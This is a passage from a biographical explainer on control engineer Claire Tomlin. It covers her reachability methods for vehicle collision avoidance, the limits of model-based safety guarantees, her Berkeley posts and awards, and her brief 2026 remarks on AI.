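The training time hardly rises from three variables to six because the underlying problem is the same. Bansal and Tomlin concluded that the computation needed depends on how complicated the solution is, not on the number of variables. They did not expect to escape the curse of dimensionality in general, but suggested that many robotic systems may have solutions with a simpler structure than one would expect from their equations.

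The faster method loses the guarantee. A network always makes some errors, and Bansal and Tomlin acknowledged that this makes it hard to prove anything about safety. In the three-variable problem, the network's unsafe set differed from the reference solution by only 0.43 percent of its volume. But even a small error matters if it labels an unsafe state as safe, and with nine or ten variables there was no reference solution for comparison. In 2025 Tomlin and her co-authors still described certifying learned safe sets as an open research topic.

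### Avoiding one aircraft and hitting another

Engineers usually handle three vehicles by checking each pair separately. In the nine-variable problem, DeepReach also found positions that were safe for every pair, yet from which a pursuer could force the other two vehicles to collide with each other. Designers of air taxi networks worry about these regions, which researchers call *leaky corners*, because many aircraft may have to share narrow corridors.

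Choi, Aloor and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety*, tried to keep vehicles out of leaky corners. Tomlin and Hamsa Balakrishnan of MIT supervised the work. The system has three layers. The first is a policy trained by *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions and learns from rewards. It steers each vehicle towards its destination and tries to avoid having more than one other vehicle close by. The second layer finds the neighbour that poses the most urgent threat. The third, a safety filter, makes the smallest change to the planned action that will keep the two vehicles apart.

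The filter acts more gradually than the switch in Fisac's framework. It uses a safety margin *B*, which is the closest the two vehicles will come if both do their best to stay apart, minus the distance they are required to keep. The filter's rule is

d*B*/d*t* ≥ −*γB*

With *γ* set at 0.5 per second, a margin of 100 metres may shrink by up to 50 metres a second, a margin of 10 metres by up to 5, and a margin of zero not at all. For a pair of air taxis, *B* depends on only five variables, so a graphics processor could compute it on a grid within an hour. In this design, the older method still supplies the guarantee for each pair, and machine learning is used to manage crowding, which the older method cannot handle.

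The learned policy receives a penalty only when two or more other vehicles are nearby and approaching. The filter is off for the first half of training, and then the required distance grows from zero to its full value. Without this gradual start, the policy tends to become too conservative.

The full system was compared with a policy trained without the filter or the penalty, in simulations of air taxis over the San Francisco Bay. The air taxis had to stay 1,500 feet apart and could not fly slower than 60 knots, so they could not stop to let one another pass. When eight routes merged into one corridor, the full system cut the average journey from 676 seconds to 451, and the share of recorded moments in which two vehicles were too close fell from 0.055 percent to 0.021 percent. With 16 vehicles on two crossing corridors, the average journey fell from 987 seconds to 661, but the share of moments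 with vehicles too close barely changed, at 0.056 percent against 0.058.

The case for greater efficiency is therefore stronger than the case for greater safety, at least for air taxis. The system did better with small drones, which can stop. In simulations with eight drones, it never violated the required distance, while two rival methods did so about 9 percent of the time. With the system, three real drones flew a shared course in 13 seconds. Under a policy trained without the filter, they took 25 seconds, and one drone missed a waypoint and had to go round again. Choi and colleagues state that their guarantee covers only pairs of vehicles and that they considered only horizontal movement.

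### What if the model is wrong?

The main objection to all this work is that a guarantee holds only if the equations of motion, the limits on the disturbance and the definition of failure are right. Fisac and his co-authors agree that the guarantee depends on the model, and they call this a fundamental limitation of any model-based safety analysis.

Tomlin's research on trucks that drive close together in a *platoon* shows how much can depend on such assumptions. With Assad Alam of the Swedish truck maker Scania and two other engineers, she assumed that the truck in front might behave in the worst possible way. *Guaranteeing safety for heavy duty vehicle platooning* (2014) presents their results and road experiments. At the top legal speed on Swedish highways, two identical trucks with automatic control needed a gap of only 1.2 metres.

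It matters that the trucks are identical. If both brake equally hard, the gap only has to cover the delay before the second one reacts, and at 80 km/h a truck covers 1.2 metres in about a twentieth of a second. If the follower has worn brakes or a heavier load, it needs much more room. Later engineers applied the same approach to longer platoons. *Cooperative look-ahead control for fuel-efficient and safe heavy-duty vehicle platooning* (2015) counts a platoon as safe only if the followers can avoid a collision no matter what any truck in the platoon does, and includes each vehicle's braking capacity in the calculation.

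One reply to the objection is to assume wider limits, but that reduces usable space and performance. Fisac's framework is a better reply because it measures the disturbance and makes the vehicle retreat when the measurements stop matching the model. That helped when the fan came on, but it makes safety probable rather than certain, and the probability is only as good as the statistical model behind it. For example, the quadrotor's ten-second estimate was supposed to be 95 percent reliable in every state, yet it produced a safe region that was too large. The check also needs some warning. The airflow from the fan grew stronger towards the floor, so the quadrotor could detect the change before it reached the most dangerous part. A sudden failure, such as a broken rotor, might leave no time to retreat.

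Another reply is that doing without a model is worse. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) compares the main families of methods by what each can guarantee, and lists "none intrinsic" for reinforcement learning without a model of the machine. Methods that use Gaussian processes can usually guarantee, with a stated probability, that safety limits will be respected, and engineers can add a safety filter to some learned controllers. The survey is not a wholly independent verdict on this approach, because one of its lead authors, Melanie Zeilinger, also worked on Fisac's framework. It does show that the approach has become common. It reviews ten years of special sessions at a leading control conference, with 182 papers from more than 100 institutions, and lists Hamilton-Jacobi reachability among the recurring tools. It still includes verification and reliable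 deployment among the field's challenges.

Neither reply helps if the engineers have defined failure wrongly. In the quadrotor experiments, failure meant touching the floor or a ceiling at 2.8 metres. The calculation left out walls because a separate controller was supposed to keep the quadrotor steady sideways. More flight data would have improved the estimate of the disturbance, but it would not have added walls to the definition of failure.

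## What posts and honours followed, and what has she said about AI?

Tomlin's term as chair of Berkeley's EECS department ended in June 2025, though CITRIS still lists her as chair. "Guiding Berkeley's largest academic department into new territory", an article published that August, looked back on her tenure. A summary of it in the online bookmark collection *Academic Data Science* credits her with helping to expand the faculty "dramatically", but gives no figure. It also credits her with a project to honour the department's history and with placing EECS under two colleges at once, a first for the university.

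Each Berkeley college has a dean who is responsible for its teaching, staff, budget and fundraising. EECS now belongs to both the College of Engineering and Berkeley's newest college, the College of Computing, Data Science, and Society. According to *Dean, College of Engineering* (2025), a profile that the search firm WittKieffer wrote for candidates to lead the engineering college, the department's professors hold appointments in both colleges, and the two deans support the department together. Much of the department is due to move into the Gateway, the new college's building, and the engineering dean will then have to help decide who gets the vacated space. The firm told candidates that both colleges needed the partnership to succeed, and that a new college brought challenges as well as opportunities. The arrangement was therefore still being worked out when Tomlin's term ended.

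Before the James and Katherine Lau professorship, Tomlin held the Charles A. Desoer Chair in Engineering. She still held it in August 2022, according to DARPA's speaker biography *Dr. Claire Tomlin*. Desoer had taught at Berkeley. The Stanford engineer Stephen Boyd has said that he fell into control engineering as a doctoral student there, influenced by Desoer and Shankar Sastry, who later supervised Tomlin.

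In January 2012 she also became an affiliate of the Life Sciences Division at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, according to her IEEE Control Systems Society biography. By 2019 she was a "biological faculty engineer" in the laboratory's Biological Systems and Engineering Division, although she did most of her research on campus (Berkeley Lab, 2019). The post continued the move into biology she had planned when she won the MacArthur Fellowship.

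Her main outside service was in mathematics. From 2009 to 2015 she sat on the science advisory board of the Institute for Pure and Applied Mathematics (IPAM) at the University of California, Los Angeles. According to IPAM's *Claire Tomlin elected to National Academy of Engineering* (2019), she also gave one of its tenth-anniversary lectures and helped organise a long programme, planned for spring 2020, on Hamilton-Jacobi equations with many variables. She and Somil Bansal tackled the same problem with a neural network in DeepReach (2020).

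### What did the later honours recognise?

IEEE, a professional society for electrical engineers, made Tomlin a Fellow in its class of 2011, though some biographies give the year as 2010. Fellow is the society's highest grade of membership, and engineers cannot apply for it themselves. IEEE cited her work on hybrid control and its applications to air traffic, drones and systems biology, the study of how genes and proteins work together in networks.

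The IEEE Transportation Technologies Award for 2017 had a narrower basis. Winter (2016), in *FORCES researcher Claire Tomlin wins IEEE Award*, reported that it recognised her design of collision-avoidance protocols and her safety checks on avionics, the electronic systems in an aircraft. A protocol here is a set of rules for each aircraft to follow, such as the matching turns in her 1998 paper. The avionics work dealt with the mode switches described earlier, and according to the National Academy of Engineering, she applied her methods to the switching rules in avionics and to controllers built into aircraft. The award's criteria are sustained technical work, leadership and an impact on the profession or on society, so Tomlin could meet them even if no airline had adopted her software.

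In January 2016, the American Institute for Medical and Biological Engineering (AIMBE) announced that its fellows had elected her to join them for her biological work. The citation in AIMBE's *Claire J. Tomlin, Ph.D* is for mathematical models that "link molecular networks to the cellular processes they control". One example is the fruit-fly model, which linked proteins to the direction of the wing's hairs.

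Two honours came from Sweden, where she had worked with the truck maker Scania. The Swedish Research Council gave her its Tage Erlander guest professorship, which the National Academy of Engineering dates to 2009 and the IEEE Control Systems Society to 2010. In November 2016 the technical university KTH awarded her an honorary doctorate at Stockholm City Hall, alongside the particle physicist Manfred Lindner. Callahan, in *Visionary researchers to receive doctoral honors*, quotes the faculty council calling her "an exceptional, inspiring teacher". The council also praised her leadership in using information technology to improve health and the environment. It did not name particular projects, but both the truck platoons and the Berkeley thermostat experiments aimed to save energy. The council also credited her with strengthening KTH's research on hybrid systems through joint projects, and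 Tomlin said that she had "very much enjoyed and benefited from" those collaborations.

Two national academies elected her in 2019. The National Academy of Engineering announced her election on 7 February, in a class of 86 American and 18 foreign members. It cited her for tools used to design "safety-focused control of cyberphysical systems", which are systems such as aircraft or power grids that depend on software to control physical equipment.

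The American Academy of Arts and Sciences then elected her in April, listing her among its computer scientists. It credits her as the first to develop protocols for drones to keep themselves apart and lists her collision-avoidance work with NASA, Honeywell and Boeing. In 2020 the International Federation of Automatic Control made her a Fellow.

### The Bellman award

In 2026 Tomlin won the Richard E. Bellman Control Heritage Award, which the American Automatic Control Council has presented since 1979. The council considers it the highest professional recognition for control engineers and scientists in the United States. The citation was for "foundational work in the design of safe control systems", with applications to autopilots, autonomous vehicles and collision avoidance between aircraft. The council had also given her its Eckman Award for young engineers in 2003.

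Tomlin was 56 or 57, which is young for the Bellman award. When Miroslav Krstić won it in 2021, in his mid-fifties, he called himself "an adolescent by Bellman award standards". Tomlin was the third woman to receive it. Naomi Leonard was the second, in 2024. Leonard was one of the two MacArthur Fellows Tomlin had named in a 2006 phone call.

Tomlin's method depends on the central idea of dynamic programming, which the mathematician Richard Bellman developed in the 1950s. A plan is the best one only if the rest of it is still the best after the first step. So the result one can guarantee now equals the result one can guarantee a moment later, provided everyone makes the best move in between.

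Suppose *V*(*x*, *t*) is the final clearance between two aircraft, meaning the distance between them at the end minus the distance they must keep. Here *x* is their state and *t* is the time. If the state changes at a rate *f*, which depends on both aircraft's actions, then over a short time Δ*t*

*V*(*x*, *t*) = max over aircraft 1's actions, min over aircraft 2's, of *V*(*x* + *f*Δ*t*, *t* + Δ*t*)

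For a small Δ*t*, the *V* on the right is roughly *V*(*x*, *t*) plus Δ*t* times its rate of change. That rate has two parts. One is ∂*V*/∂*t*, the change due to time alone, and the other comes from the motion of the aircraft. The two copies of *V*(*x*, *t*) cancel, and dividing by Δ*t* leaves

∂*V*/∂*t* + *H* = 0

where *H* is the part due to motion when both aircraft make their best moves. This is the equation from the Stanford work without its "min(0, *H*)".

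The two head-on airliners that could not turn illustrate the principle. The gap between them shrinks from 21 miles to 13 in half a minute, then to the required minimum of 5 in the next half minute. The final clearance beyond that minimum is zero, so *V* must be zero at all three points.

Bellman also named the curse of dimensionality, and some control engineers avoided his method, dynamic programming, because of the computation it needs. James Rawlings, who won the award in 2025, recalled that in the 1980s he wanted to put detailed nonlinear models of chemical processes inside a controller. He decided he could not use dynamic programming, for which he offered "my apologies to Richard Bellman", and worked on model predictive control instead. Tomlin has used both methods. The quadrotor that caught ping-pong balls planned a few steps ahead, as model predictive control does, while the one that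 learned to hover near the floor relied on a safe region computed using Bellman's principle.

Bellman turned to biology and medicine later in his career and started a journal of mathematical biology, as Eduardo Sontag pointed out when he won the Bellman award in 2022. Tomlin made a similar move, but the citation for her Bellman award covers only her engineering work.

In her acceptance speech, Tomlin said her most important thanks went to her students. She singled out Meeko Oishi, her first doctoral student, who had just won a best-paper award. Tomlin thought they had started at Stanford on the same day. Another speaker that day had advised younger colleagues to "find your superpower", and Tomlin said helping students find theirs was one of the most rewarding parts of her job.

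### Her statements on AI

Tomlin devoted much of the rest of the speech to AI. She told the American Control Conference that it "has the potential to make huge advances in automation". She said it was already changing how engineers use data for perception, prediction "and even control". A self-driving car needs all three to recognise a pedestrian, estimate where that person will walk and decide how hard to brake.

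She said these changes brought new challenges for control that were "crucial to solve, especially in system safety". She gave no examples, but her group had already faced one: nobody could prove that DeepReach's unsafe sets were correct.

Tomlin then said that AI was changing how researchers learn, explore and do research. But she thought there was "a lot of work to do" before large language models, the systems behind chatbots, could be "really helpful". Researchers would have to ask the right questions, find the right "parameterizations" and understand how the overall system works.

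She did not explain what she meant by parameterizations. Control engineers use the word for the choice of quantities that describe a problem or a controller, and that choice can determine whether a problem is solvable. In the DeepReach tests, for example, engineers could describe two vehicles with six variables or with three. If Tomlin meant this kind of choice, her point was that a language model's usefulness depends partly on how well a person has set up the problem.

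She made these brief remarks to colleagues at an awards ceremony, so they show a favourable general attitude more than a worked-out position. "To me, the time is right to embrace the future," she said, because there was so much important work to do. Rawlings had also discussed AI in his speech the year before, when he advised young researchers on choosing a subject. He expected them to be considering machine learning and language models, and recalled that neural networks had also been fashionable in the late 1980s. He urged them to keep the field's strong ties to applications and to pick an area where they were eager to work out why a new technique succeeds. Tomlin's call for researchers to understand the overall system is similar to his advice.

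She had appeared at public events on AI before. DARPA listed her for a five-minute slot called "AI: More Than Just a Force Multiplier" on 30 August 2022, and for a 45-minute session on the future of autonomous vehicles the next day. In 2023 she took part in a panel called "The AI Revolution". The titles do not show what she said there.

In the 2026 speech, Tomlin did not discuss whether AI could cause a catastrophe, how governments should regulate it, or alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Her profiles from DARPA, CITRIS and the two national academies do not include her views on these subjects either. Her research does not reveal them, since an engineer who proves that two drones cannot collide might hold almost any opinion on the dangers of advanced AI.

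The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' profile of Tomlin uses the phrase "Safe AI" narrowly, for a system that learns its objectives from data "while maintaining safety". The academy considers her reachability work the basis of Safe AI. That description is generous, since engineers in the field also use several other methods. It fits her quadrotor experiments well, because the engineers could state in advance exactly what counted as a failure.
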